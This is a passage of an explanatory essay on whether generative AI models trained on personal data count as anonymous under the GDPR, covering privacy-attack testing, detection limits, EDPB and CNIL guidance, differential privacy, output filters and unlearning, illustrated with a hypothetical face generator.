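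The helpline should presume that its fine-tuned synthesiser is not anonymous, because attacks that need only a few clips have worked on similar models. The company with 10,000 speakers has a more plausible case for anonymity if each speaker contributed only a few minutes, but it would have to produce most of the evidence itself. At a minimum, it should generate voices without samples, run a membership test with unused clips of its most heavily represented speakers, and search for memorised names and addresses if the model also produces text.

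## Judging whether the remaining risk is insignificant

If the company attacks its face generator with the methods described so far and recovers nobody's data, it must still decide whether that is enough to call the model anonymous. The EDPB requires the likelihood of obtaining someone's data from the model to be insignificant, but sets no numerical threshold. The attacks may also have failed only because they were weak.

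### One person is enough

The standard applies to each person in the training data, whereas most tests report a share or an average. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB accepts that a dataset need not protect everyone equally well. But if the remaining risk is more than insignificant for some people, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the holder treats their data separately.

The clinic with the table of patients could move the row for its only pilot to another file and assess the remaining rows. The company can't separate a memorised portrait from the rest of the model in this way, because the weights that produce it also produce everyone else's faces.

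### What a failed attack rules out

Suppose the company picks 10,000 of its million people at random, tries to extract a portrait of each, and recovers none. If the attack would work on a share p of all the people, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^10,000,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. The company can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the attack would work on at most 0.03% of the people. (A handy shortcut for this limit is 3 divided by the number of people tested.) But 0.03% of a million is 300 people. The result fits a model with no retrievable portraits, and it also fits one with 300.

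Testing a larger sample may not help much. If the attack would work on only one of a million people, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including her. For a 95% chance, the company would have to test 950,000 people.

The limit of 300 also applies only to the attack that the company used. Suppose the company generated 100 pictures from each person's caption, and the model returns a memorised portrait once in 500 pictures on average. The attack then has an 18% chance of finding each person whose portrait the model has memorised (1 − 0.998^100), and the limit rises from 300 people to about 1,650. An attacker who generated 1,000 pictures per caption would find 86% of those people. A better attack might also find people whom the company's attack would miss no matter how many pictures it generated.

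Testing even one person thoroughly also takes a very large number of pictures. Suppose the company generates 10,000 pictures from the caption of the woman with the scarf, and none of them shows her. The chance of getting her portrait is then at most 0.03% per picture, again with 95% confidence. If the chance were that high, someone else who generated 10,000 pictures would have a 95% chance of getting her portrait. To be confident that such an attacker would succeed less than 1% of the time, the company would need to generate about 3 million pictures from her caption without a match. It could do this for a few hundred people, but for a million people it would need three trillion pictures.

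### Testing the most exposed people first

Random sampling is also a poor way to find the people most at risk. Suppose 500 people in the collection have portraits that appear more than 100 times. A random sample of 10,000 people would include about five of them. The company should test all 500, along with anyone else it has reason to worry about, such as people whose names appear in the captions. If it recovers a recognisable portrait of any of them, the model is not anonymous and the company can stop testing.

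If it recovers none of the 500, it has good evidence about the people most at risk. But it cannot apply the 3/n shortcut to the whole collection, because the 500 are not a random sample of the million. It should still test some of the others at random, in case it was wrong about who was most at risk. Researchers disagree, for instance, about whether models memorise unusual faces sooner than ordinary ones.

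Averages can hide exposed people in membership tests too. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% found 4% of training records overall but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. They also cite research in which different attacks, and even repeated runs of the same attack, flagged largely different records. A company that runs one attack once may therefore miss someone a second run would find.

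### Treating a privacy test as a measurement

The EDPB asks for tests without explaining how to design them or how much weight to give the results. Brännvall and colleagues, of the Swedish research institute RISE, addressed this problem in their reply to the consultation on the draft and developed their response in their November 2026 paper. They distinguish three kinds of evidence.

Formal evidence is a mathematical proof that the model's dependence on any one person's data stays below a limit, whatever attack somebody tries. Differential privacy is the standard example. Empirical evidence comes from running attacks on the model. Indirect evidence is information about how the developer built the model, such as its size, the number of training items, and how much better it performs on its training data than on new data. A large performance gap suggests that the model has memorised some of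 its training data, but memorisation can also occur when the gap is small.

Indirect evidence might sometimes be enough, for example when a hospital releases a simple statistical model with a few coefficients calculated from several thousand patients. It is much less likely to be enough for a face generator with a gigabyte of weights. Unless the company trained the generator with a strict formal privacy guarantee, judging whether the remaining risk is insignificant depends mostly on testing the model with attacks.

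Brännvall and colleagues want testers to treat an attack like a laboratory measurement and state its detection limit, the smallest leak it would reliably find. In their example, a membership test wrongly flags one in 1,000 records that were not in the training data. If the model leaks nothing, the test still flags one of 1,000 training records on average, and it flags three or more 8% of the time. They therefore count a result as different from chance only if the test flags at least four records. The table gives the detection limit for tests of different sizes, on the generous assumption that the attack flags every record that leaks.

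| Training records tested | Flags expected by chance | Flags needed | Smallest leak found 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 0.67% (about 7 records) |
| 10,000 | 10 | 16 | 0.13% (about 13 records) |
| 100,000 | 100 | 118 | 0.036% (about 36 records) |

A larger test can detect leakage that affects a smaller share of records, but that share amounts to more records, because a larger test also produces more false alarms, which hide the real leaks. None of these tests could reliably find a single exposed person. If the attack flags only one in ten of the records that leak, the smallest share that the smallest test can detect rises from 0.67% to 6.8%. Extraction needs only one recovered portrait to show a leak, because a near-copy of a training portrait is practically never a false alarm.

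A test can also be biased if the people tested are more typical than those most at risk, or if the tester limits computing. In an earlier study, Brännvall and colleagues attacked an image classifier using 64 shadow models, which are imitations trained for comparison, and identified 12.9% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%. With eight shadow models, one version of the attack identified 9.2% and another only 2.7%. A company that chose the last version would report a leak about one-fifth as large as the 64-model attack found in the same classifier.

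One way to validate a privacy test is to run it on cases where the tester already knows the answer. The developers of Anonymeter, a tool that measures privacy risk in artificial tables, built tables with a known share of copied records to see whether the reported risk rose with that share. It mostly did, but for one of the three attacks, the reported risk did not rise with the share on two of the datasets. Running the tool only on real releases would not have revealed this weakness.

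The company could do something similar by planting invented faces in its training data, some of them once and others 10 or 100 times. If its attack misses faces that it planted 100 times, its failure to find the woman's portrait means very little. If the attack finds nearly all of them, a failure to find real people's portraits is more convincing. The company would still be assuming that the model memorises real portraits about as easily as planted ones. It would also have to plant the faces before training, so it could not test a finished model this way without retraining it.

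Other regulators already make such demands. According to Brännvall and colleagues, EU rules on drug residues in farm animals allow a laboratory to use a screening method only if it wrongly passes at most 5% of the samples that break the limit. International banking rules sort banks' risk models into three zones by how often their forecasts fail in 250 observations, and in the middle zone the supervisor asks for more information before acting. A data protection authority could do the same when a privacy test is inconclusive. Brännvall and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, under which a tester compares the upper confidence limit, instead of the measured value, with the permitted level. In the company's test of 10,000 people, the tester would therefore compare 0.03% with the permitted level, even though the measured value was zero.

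The comparison with laboratories has a weakness, which the paper acknowledges. A chemist can prepare a sample with a known amount of a drug and expect the next sample to behave in much the same way. A privacy tester has to create the leak artificially, and an attack that works on one model may fail on another with different data or settings. The paper does not test its proposals on real models, and it leaves lawyers to decide how large a risk is acceptable. But its case for reporting detection limits does not depend on the analogy, because without those limits a regulator cannot tell whether a test found no leak because the model is safe or because the test was careless.

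### What the company has to document

The company has to show that its model is anonymous, because Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law. If a regulator cannot confirm from the company's documents that the company took effective measures to anonymise the model, the EDPB says the regulator may conclude that the company has failed in this duty. The regulator would not have to extract a portrait from the model first. Such a finding would lead the regulator to examine whether the company complies with the rest of the GDPR, though it would not prove that the weights contain personal data.

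In the 2024 Opinion, the EDPB tells regulators to start with the model's design. They should look at how the company chose its sources, whether it removed or pseudonymised personal data before training, and whether it used training methods that limit memorisation. They should also consider measures that change the model's output. They should then check whether the company, or an outside auditor, reviewed its code and confirmed that it built the model as planned.

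The attacks on the EDPB's list are attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. The EDPB warns that a model's resistance to one attack is evidence only about that attack. It also lets regulators expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. The presence or absence of any single item on its lists is not decisive.

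The EDPB would ideally like the company's file to include:

- the data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not making one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer
- the measures that reduce the chance of identification, for each source of training data, and the attackers the company had in mind
- an analysis of the model's theoretical resistance, including the amount of training data relative to the number of weights
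- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results
- what the company has told customers and the people in the photographs about any remaining risk

Even with all of this information, a regulator could still be unable to judge a company's tests. Brännvall and colleagues propose a test report that also includes the detection limit, the results for the most exposed people, and the circumstances that would require a new test. They want the tester to choose the attacks and pass criteria in advance, because someone who can choose among several results afterwards is likely to find a reassuring one. For the same reason, the tester should not answer to the people who want to release the model.

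### What national authorities advise

The most detailed national guidance comes from the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) asks for a documented analysis of every model trained on personal data, and for attack tests in most cases. It lists warning signs that make a test necessary:

- identifying training data, such as face photographs and voice extracts
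- rare or duplicated items
- many weights relative to the amount of data
- fine-tuning on personal data
- a model whose purpose is to generate content similar to its training data
- published attacks on comparable models

The company's face generator shows at least three of these signs, so the company cannot realistically avoid testing it. The CNIL adds that a model with none of these signs may still have memorised personal data.

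The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attack and moving to harder ones. If one succeeds, the company can either stop and assume that everything in the training data is equally easy to extract, or keep testing to find out which data is really at risk. In the CNIL's example, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple prompts retrieve personal data from the public text. The hospital then knows that the GDPR applies, but it can try further attacks to find out whether it has to protect the model as if anyone could read the medical reports. A company that only wants to know whether its generator is anonymous can stop once an easy attack succeeds.

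Few companies have staff who can turn research papers into working tests. In June 2025, the CNIL and its partners started an 18-month project to build a shared software library for such tests (CNIL, *PANAME*, 2025). The partners are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation experts at PEReN, and a research project on privacy. They released the first version on 7 December 2026, according to Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026).

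PANAME runs membership inference, reconstruction and attribute inference attacks, with or without access to the model's internals, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. It guides the user from connecting the model to producing a report, and about thirty companies tried it before the release. Its developers stress that a model may still leak data even if the tests find no leaks.

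A shared tool makes results easier to compare, but strong tests remain expensive. In the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try the library, the partners asked applicants whether they could supply shadow models, which some attacks require. A company that can barely afford to train its generator once cannot supply them and will be limited to weaker attacks. The CNIL also notes that testing a model trained on personal data can itself be processing under the GDPR. The company therefore needs a legal basis for the test and should restrict access to any portraits it recovers.

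Other authorities ask for less detail. Brännvall and colleagues report that Findata, the Finnish authority that controls the reuse of health data, has researchers fill in a 28-question form before they take a model out of its secure environment. Only one of the questions is about whether they have tested the model against attacks. In Britain, the Information Commissioner requires a "motivated intruder" test, in which a reasonably competent person with access to public resources tries to identify someone. The guidance does not explain how to check that the intruder was good enough.

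The Swedish authority examined a case in which two healthcare providers wanted to train a model jointly without exchanging patient records. It concluded that neither provider could rule out gaining access to the other's personal data, because each would hold the finished model and could use its own records to attack it. The authority limited this conclusion to that project. It ran no attacks to reach the conclusion, so a regulator may reject a claim of anonymity simply because a known attack is plausible.

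None of this guidance specifies how many portraits an attack may recover, or how high a confidence limit may be, before the risk stops being insignificant. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set values for differential privacy. A company that wants a threshold therefore has to choose its own and justify it.

### How long a verdict lasts

A finding that a model is anonymous can stop being valid as attacks improve, and the EDPB holds the controller accountable for any processing from then on. A leak can have the same effect if the company had relied on keeping the leaked information secret.

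The company can build in a margin by assuming a better-equipped attacker, for example by generating 5,000 pictures per caption when a typical attacker today would generate 500. Brännvall and colleagues warn that this covers an attacker with more resources or knowledge, but may not cover one with a better method. They read the draft as excluding unforeseeable attacks, even under the simplified approach, which ignores differences between holders. They note, however, that the draft's wording allows a broader reading.

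The CNIL recommends regular checks as part of a provider's security duties. If someone later extracts personal data, the provider may escape liability, provided that it had done and documented a sufficient analysis, the new attack was unforeseeable, and it reacts properly. This protects careful developers but doesn't help people whose portraits are already circulating. It will also rarely help a company that ran one weak test, because it is easy to foresee that someone might succeed with an attack that was already public.

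Rechecking a model becomes much harder after the company deletes the training photographs, because it can no longer compare a suspicious picture with the originals. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that tests its model, releases it, and then receives an erasure request from someone in the training data. If the test report contains only an average, the company can tell that person almost nothing.

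The company should therefore finish its tests before deleting anything and record the results for the most exposed people separately. It would have to keep that record secure, because a list of people's names and the prompts most likely to retrieve their portraits is itself personal data and would be useful to an attacker.

### Can testing ever show that nobody is at risk?

A developer could object that the standard is impossible to meet. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen people could miss 300 retrievable portraits, and even a test of all million people would cover only the attacks that the company tried. If "insignificant for any data subject" means that tests must show that nobody is exposed, no large generator can be anonymous. The EDPB cannot have intended this, since it accepts that some models trained on personal data are anonymous.

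The usual reply is that the legal test covers only realistic means of identification and does not require zero risk. The figure of 300 is also an upper limit on how many people's portraits the attack could retrieve, not a forecast of how many people somebody will identify. To identify the woman through the query service, a customer would have to enter a suitable prompt, generate enough pictures, recognise that one shows a real person, and find out who she is. If the model returns her portrait once in 500 pictures and the company allows 50 pictures per account, a customer who enters her caption has about a 10% chance of obtaining it. He may then assume the face is invented, because he has probably seen it only once.

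This reply is correct about the law, but it is less convincing when applied to a colleague who can enter the woman's name and recognise the result, or to a customer who opens several accounts. It is weakest when the weights are published, because nobody limits how many pictures people generate.

The reply also does not excuse a weak test. The GDPR tolerates a small chance that somebody will identify the woman, but that does not let a company treat the chance as small because it has not looked hard enough to know. If a company's attack recovered nobody but also missed the faces it had planted, the company has learned almost nothing about the risk, and under the accountability principle it is responsible for that gap.

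Evidence other than attacks also counts. Suppose the company removed duplicates, stopped training before the model began to copy, recovered nearly all the faces it had planted repeatedly in the training data, and recovered none of the real people it considered most exposed. It would then have good reason to think that a man whose photograph appeared once is safe, even if it never tested him. A regulator could reasonably accept that the remaining risk is insignificant for a query service with effective limits. The same evidence is less convincing for published weights, because it does not cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

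## Changing a model so that it passes

If its tests recover the portrait of the woman with the scarf, the company can change the photographs, the training method, the finished weights or the service through which customers reach the model. Changing the photographs or the training method requires retraining the generator, but it protects people against anyone who later obtains the weights. A filter on the service is quicker to build but protects people only from customers.

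### Cleaning the photographs

Removing duplicates from the training data is the obvious first step, because repetition is the best-documented cause of memorisation. It mainly reduces the risk of singling out. Software computes an embedding for every picture, groups pictures that are nearly the same, and keeps one from each group. This takes little computation compared with training. Searching only for identical files would take even less, but it would miss many copies because websites crop, resize and recompress the pictures they repost.

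Even a good search for duplicates misses some repetition. A picture that recurs with one part changed may not count as a duplicate, and Webster found such copies even after deduplication. A model can also learn a woman's face from two hundred different photographs of her, none of which is a duplicate. The company could limit the number of photographs per person, but it would probably have to run face recognition on the whole collection to find them, which means processing biometric data.

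Deleting names from the captions reduces linkability, because a colleague can no longer type in the woman's name and get her face, but customers can no longer request well-known people by name either. The portrait may still be in the weights, and someone could extract it with other words from the caption or with no prompt at all.

Blurring every face in the training images suits a model that draws streets or kitchens, but a face generator would learn to draw blurred faces. Blurring makes both singling out and linkage harder, but it leaves tattoos, name badges and hospital beds visible. It also depends on software finding the faces. If the software finds 99% of the faces in 5 million portraits, it leaves 50,000 unblurred.

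Researchers also disagree about what blurring protects. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (2025) treats the blurred version of a picture as public and protects only the rest. In *Decomposing Private Image Generation via Coarse-to-Fine Wavelet Modeling*, Bayrooti, Esteves and colleagues (2026) assume nearly the opposite, that facial features and shapes are the sensitive part and fine texture is generic. Their assumption is more plausible for faces, since people often recognise a friend in a small or blurry photograph.

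A developer who needs realistic pictures can replace each face with a different one. *Picture the Epsilon* (Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues, 2026) warns that software can alter a face substantially and still leave enough of it for face recognition to identify the person. Looking at the altered pictures is therefore a poor way to test whether people can still be identified.

*Anonymizing Machine Learning Models* (Goldsteen, Ezov and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method for models trained on tables. It puts records into groups of at least k similar ones, replaces each group with one representative record, and retrains the model on the result. The paper concluded that the retrained model was no longer personal information under the GDPR. That conclusion was premature, because k-anonymity does not prevent predicate singling out. The method is also no use for portraits, because, as the paper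 acknowledges, it needs structured data and works badly when the records are highly unique.

### Training on synthetic faces

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest that developers consider synthetic data before they collect personal data and, where feasible, replace some or all of the real data with it afterwards. A model trained without real photographs cannot fail any of the criteria because of them, but the company then has to apply the same criteria to whatever generated the synthetic faces.

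Graphics software can render faces from three-dimensional models. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) started with 100,000 such faces from Microsoft. These faces should carry little risk, unless the renderer's templates are scans of a few real people. But the researchers still had to fine-tune their generator on photographs to make it imitate real collections.

Other synthetic faces come from generators that trained on real people, and researchers have found recognisable people in several such datasets. Training a new generator on these pictures can make a leak worse. Suppose an older generator returns the woman's portrait once in 50,000 pictures. A collection of 5 million synthetic faces would then contain about 100 copies of it, which may be enough for the new generator to memorise it. The company should therefore remove duplicates from the synthetic faces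 too, and compare them with the older generator's training photographs.

A check on average distances is not enough. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe the usual check for artificial tables. The vendor measures how far each artificial record is from the nearest training record, then compares the average or the fifth percentile with the same figure for real records left out of training. Ganev and De Cristofaro built a set that passes even though it contains three slightly altered copies of unusual training records, along with 70 copies of one harmless point. The three altered copies make up only 4% of the set, so they fall below the fifth percentile and do not affect that figure.

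### Differential privacy

Cleaning works only if the company guesses correctly what the model will memorise. Differential privacy instead limits how much the finished model can depend on any item in the training data. A training process A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two collections D and D′ that differ by one item and every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

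D and D′ are interchangeable, so the limit applies in both directions. Training produces a set of weights, and S can stand for any property of them, such as returning an image of a woman in a scarf in response to a certain prompt. Suppose training without her photograph would produce such weights 1% of the time. If ε (epsilon) is 1, training with her photograph can produce them at most 2.7% of the time, plus δ (delta).

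A smaller ε gives more privacy. The δ allows for rare failures and must be very small. A process that only publishes each photograph in full with a probability of one in a million satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, but with 5 million photographs it would publish five on average. Developers therefore choose a δ far below one divided by the number of items.

Differential privacy uses nearly the same comparison as the EDPB's with-and-without test for No Inference. It lets the company limit the difference in advance, without training a second model to measure it.

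The standard method, DP-SGD, changes every training step. The software picks a random batch of about B photographs. For each one it computes a gradient g, the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error on that photograph. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, the software shortens it to C, so that an unusual portrait cannot pull the weights much harder than an ordinary one. Then it adds random noise Z to the sum:

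average gradient = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + Z].

Each number in the noise Z has a standard deviation of σC, so a larger σ gives more privacy. The noise hides what any one photograph contributed, but the model can still learn patterns that thousands of photographs share. Because the noise does not grow with the batch, it obscures those patterns less when batches are large. Archbold and colleagues used batches of 8,192 pictures. Each training step adds some privacy loss, which the developer adds up over the whole run to get the final ε.

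The guarantee covers the weights and everything anyone computes from them, including any number of pictures the model generates and any second model trained only on those pictures. Fine-tuning on more personal photographs adds to the privacy loss.

### What epsilon lets an attacker conclude

With pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, the weights can multiply the odds that an item was in the training data by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts from even odds can therefore reach a confidence of at most

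e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Highest confidence from 50% | Highest confidence from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 20 | 485 million | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The definition also limits the attack success rates that testers report. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a membership attack can find at most 0.27% of the members if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the limit is 99.97%, which rules out almost nothing.

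These are upper limits, and real attacks usually do much worse. Ganev and De Cristofaro note that testers come close to the limit only by giving the attacker unrealistic advantages. But an ε of 8 does not prove that membership inference will fail in practice, so a company that claims this is relying on its attack tests.

Apart from δ, an ε of 8 rules out near-copies of a photograph that occurs once in the training data, even though an attacker might still learn almost for certain that the photograph was there. A model that never trained on the woman's portrait has practically no chance of producing a near-copy of it, and training on the portrait can multiply that chance by at most 2,981, which leaves it negligible. The protection against a mere likeness falls in between. If an invented face has a one-in-a-million chance of matching her, an ε of 8 limits the chance to 0.3% for a single attempt,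 but for an attacker who generates 1,000 faces the limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

Some figures called "epsilon" do not guarantee privacy. Zareian Jahromi and colleagues tested four ways of calculating an "epsilon" from embeddings, using artificial data for which they knew the true value. Two gave large values even when two identities produced identical distributions. Only one gave a valid lower limit on the true ε, and that limit was often zero. A valid lower limit can show that a claimed guarantee is false, but not that a model is private.

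### A photograph or a person

The guarantee depends on what counts as one item. In most work on image generators, including that of Archbold and Bayrooti and their colleagues, an item is one picture. But the EDPB protects people, and its definition of a record can include every photograph of the same person.

Suppose a model has an ε of 1 per photograph and the training data contains 20 photographs of the woman. Removing each photograph multiplies the limit by e, so ε for her as a person is 20. An attacker's odds can then grow by a factor of 485 million, which is no protection in practice. The standard conversion also multiplies δ by (e^20 − 1)/(e − 1), or about 280 million, so a δ of one in a million rises above 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. More careful accounting can give a better figure, but the guarantee for a person will still be weaker than the guarantee for a single photograph.

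The example is realistic. CelebA, one of the collections that Archbold and colleagues used, has 202,599 pictures of 10,177 people, or about 20 each. Duplicates have the same effect, so a portrait that appears 300 times has an ε of 300. Removing duplicates makes the guarantee more meaningful and memorisation less likely.

The company can protect people directly by treating all of a person's photographs as one item. The software combines the photographs' gradients and shortens the total to C, so 20 photographs have no more influence than one. The company must then know which pictures show the same person, which may again require face recognition. If the software treats one woman as two people, her ε doubles. The EDPB also notes that the same information can belong to more than one person's record, as a wedding photograph does. Keeping one portrait per person would be simpler, but the company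 would lose 4 million of its 5 million photographs.

### What the guarantee costs in picture quality

Researchers usually measure picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower scores are better, and scores from different experiments are not directly comparable. Archbold and colleagues fine-tuned their generator on 64-by-64-pixel pictures from CelebA and FairFace, a more varied collection. Bayrooti and colleagues compared three methods on captioned celebrity portraits. Their own method, DP-Wavelet, trains privately on a coarse version of each picture and uses a public model to add the fine detail. DP-LDM privately fine-tunes part of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and DP-LlamaGen privately fine-tunes a model that builds a picture piece by piece.

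| Experiment | No privacy guarantee | ε = 10 per picture | ε = 1 per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archbold and colleagues, CelebA | 10.1 | 15.9 | 38.7 |
| Archbold and colleagues, FairFace | 12.2 | 31.2 | 62.4 |
| Bayrooti and colleagues, DP-Wavelet | 18.2 | 22.2 | 39.4 |
| Bayrooti and colleagues, DP-LDM | 25.7 | 22.9 | 25.9 |
| Bayrooti and colleagues, DP-LlamaGen | 32.5 | 63.7 | 74.2 |

At ε = 10 most of the generators still produce usable pictures, but the ε for someone with 20 photographs in the training data is 200. At ε = 1 the damage is severe in four of the five rows. Archbold and colleagues also trained classifiers on the generated CelebA faces to recognise features such as glasses in real photographs. The average AUC fell from 0.89 without differential privacy to 0.79 at ε = 10 and 0.55 at ε = 1, which is close to guessing. The most private generator still produced faces, but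 they hardly reflected the features requested.

DP-LDM seems to escape the trade-off, probably because it learned little from the private portraits. Bayrooti and colleagues suspect that it adapts only weakly to new pictures. Most of its ability comes from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on web photographs without any privacy guarantee. Researchers have extracted images of recognisable people from Stable Diffusion, and private fine-tuning does not protect those people. Bayrooti and colleagues also assume that the captions are public, so a name in a caption is unprotected unless the developer also handles the text privately.

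Results on other pictures are mixed. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) reports FID scores on four image collections that are roughly two to three times as high at ε = 10 as without noise. In *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes*, a model trained on animal faces at ε = 8 produced nothing that looked like an animal face.

The loss is also uneven. On FairFace at ε = 10, the rarer demographic groups generally lost more. On CelebA, common features such as smiles and glasses also degraded badly, perhaps because they occupy only a small part of the face. Adding noise may therefore leave a company with a generator that draws some people much worse than others.

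### Filters and refusals

The company could leave the weights unchanged and control what customers receive. It can reject prompts that contain names, refuse to edit uploaded portraits, or compare every generated face with the training data and withhold the matches. These measures can help with all three criteria, but only against people who use the service.

If face-matching software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, and the company checks each generated picture against a million people, it will block 63% of invented faces by chance. A stricter threshold would block fewer, but it would also miss more real matches when a person appears in a new pose. Checking against only the 500 most exposed people would block 0.05% of invented faces. The company could tolerate that rate, but the check would protect nobody else, and the company would have to store biometric data about those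 500 people.

Suppose the model returns a particular portrait once in 500 pictures, and the filter catches 99% of those appearances. Customers then receive the portrait once in 50,000 pictures. Someone limited to 50 pictures has a 0.1% chance of getting it, but someone who opens enough accounts to generate 50,000 pictures has a 63% chance.

A refusal can reveal who was in the training data. If the service blocks the woman's face but not her sister's, a customer may conclude that only the woman was included. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe a similar problem with artificial tables, where attackers identified training records with a few queries to the privacy scores that vendors show their clients. The company could quietly generate a different face instead of refusing, though repeated attempts might still reveal a pattern.

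The EDPB recognises in its 2024 Opinion that measures applied to a model's outputs may reduce the risk from queries without making it harder to extract data directly from the model. In its 2026 draft, the EDPB adds that technical, organisational and contractual limits on access do not by themselves make data anonymous. If a model's weights are published, filters should not count towards anonymity, because anyone can run the model without them.

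### Making an image model forget a person

If the woman asks the company to remove her after training, the reliable way to do it is to delete her photographs and train the model again. This produces exactly the version without her data that the EDPB uses for comparison, but it costs as much as the original training.

Adjusting the existing weights takes less computation. The company can fine-tune the model so that her name produces a generic face, or change only the layers that connect words to pictures. Either change helps with linkability, but to address singling out and membership inference as well, the company has to target her photographs, for instance by raising the model's error on them while keeping its error on other people's photographs low.

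There is good reason to doubt that redirecting a name removes the face. The language model that Nolte and colleagues edited still gave its old answer to a reworded question, and Stable Diffusion usually kept generating a memorised portrait after Sharma and Martiniani removed the prompt. Neither experiment tested a model that had been made to forget someone, but both suggest ways to get around an edit that works only on a name. Recent attempts to make speech synthesisers forget speakers had mixed success, and worked less well as the number of speakers to be forgotten grew.

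The company should therefore try to bring the woman's face back with reworded prompts, with no prompt, and by fine-tuning the edited model on a few of her pictures. Fine-tuning can also make a model produce a face that was not in its original training data, so the result has to be interpreted with care. If the edited model produces her face after 20 training steps, but a similar model that was never trained on her pictures needs 200, the edited weights probably still contained information about her.

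Making a model forget someone can also draw attention to the person who asked to be forgotten. Anyone who has the weights from before and after the change can look for photographs on which the model's error has risen sharply. Joseph and Hoshen used the same comparison to find pictures that fine-tuning had added. If the company published the old weights, it cannot withdraw them, and the two versions together may reveal more than either alone.

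A company can therefore use forgetting to fix a leak it has already found or to answer one person's request. Forgetting cannot make a model anonymous for people whose exposure nobody has noticed.

### Does differential privacy meet all three criteria?

Ganev (2023), in *When Synthetic Data Met Regulation*, concluded that generative models with differential privacy reduce the risks of singling out, linkability and inference enough for their output to count as anonymous. Ganev and De Cristofaro now qualify this, saying it is possible when developers apply differential privacy properly and in a suitable context. Both papers are about tabular data.

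The case for differential privacy is strongest on singling out, because Cohen and Nissim proved that it prevents predicate singling out. It also makes links that depend on a person's own data harder to make, because that data has little effect on the weights. Protection against inference depends mostly on ε. If ε is 1 per person, an attacker who thinks there is a 1% chance that someone was a clinic's patient can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. If ε is 8, the limit is 97%, so the guarantee alone is not enough to show that the model meets the inference criterion.

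Researchers and regulators have not agreed on a value for ε. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that many real deployments use an ε between 1 and 20, which ranges from useful protection to almost none. The EDPB's draft does not resolve this, and *Anonymisation After SRB* points out that it gives no guidance even on when to use differential privacy.

Tables also avoid the problem of the protected unit if each person has one row, because protecting the row then protects the person. None of the results for face generators in the table above has a guarantee per person, and even with a guarantee per picture, quality is poor at an ε of 1. These results therefore don't support a developer's claim of anonymity.

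Ganev and De Cristofaro also argue that if a model generates a copy of a real record, the person can plausibly deny having been in the data, because the copy could have arisen by chance. This is believable for a row with an age, a job and a postcode, but not for a portrait that matches the original down to the scarf and the crooked bookshelf. A model correctly trained with differential privacy should practically never produce such a portrait, so if one appears, the company should suspect a hidden duplicate, unprotected pretraining or a mistake in the code. Even well-reviewed differential privacy software has contained subtle errors.

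The claim is therefore sound for a model whose ε per person is low and covers all training, including any pretraining. A face generator that meets this standard today would probably produce poor faces. A moderate ε can still rule out near-copies of photographs that occur only once in the training data, which failed attacks cannot do, however many there are. The company would then have to rely on its own tests for likenesses and membership inference, and those tests would still need to be strong.

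## What the finding changes for developers, users and the people recorded

If the company's face generator still returns the portrait of the woman with the scarf after the company has tested, changed and retested it, the GDPR applies to the model's weights as well as to the photographs. Storage counts as processing, so the company needs a legal basis even to keep the weights on its server, as well as to run them, sell them or put them online.

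One memorised portrait is enough to stop the model from being anonymous, because the EDPB's test protects each person in the training data and the company cannot remove the woman's data from the weights. Anyone who copies the model file also copies whatever lets the model draw her, so every use of the model involves her data, even if nobody can extract data about the other 999,999 people.

Those other people do not all gain the same rights over the model. Someone whose photographs were used for training can ask the company what data it holds about them, but if the model's weights retain nothing about them, the answer covers only the photographs in the training data.

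### Finding a legal basis

The company can hardly ask a million people for consent, so it would probably rely on legitimate interest. In its 2024 Opinion, the EDPB requires the interest to be lawful, clearly stated and real, and selling pictures would probably qualify. The processing must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would serve the same purpose. A careless developer could easily fail this test, because keeping the portrait in the model's weights was unnecessary if removing duplicates would have produced an equally good generator without it.

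Even then, the woman's interests and rights must not override the company's. Regulators can consider where the company found her picture, the website's privacy settings, and whether she could reasonably have expected this use. Someone who lets her employer put her portrait on a staff page probably does not expect a commercial model to reproduce it for strangers.

An advertising agency that downloads the weights for its own purposes also becomes a controller and needs its own legal basis. A customer of the query service receives only pictures, so the customer has duties only if those pictures are personal data for them. The household exemption would probably cover a hobbyist who makes pictures for private use, but not one who publishes them. The isolated laboratory with a copy of the weights may have no duties if nobody there could identify the woman.

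Article 9's stricter rules on biometric data do not automatically apply to a memorised face or voice, because a face generator or speech synthesiser does not normally identify people. But a company that computes embeddings to block certain people's faces, or to find someone's photographs in its collection, probably needs an Article 9 exception to do so.

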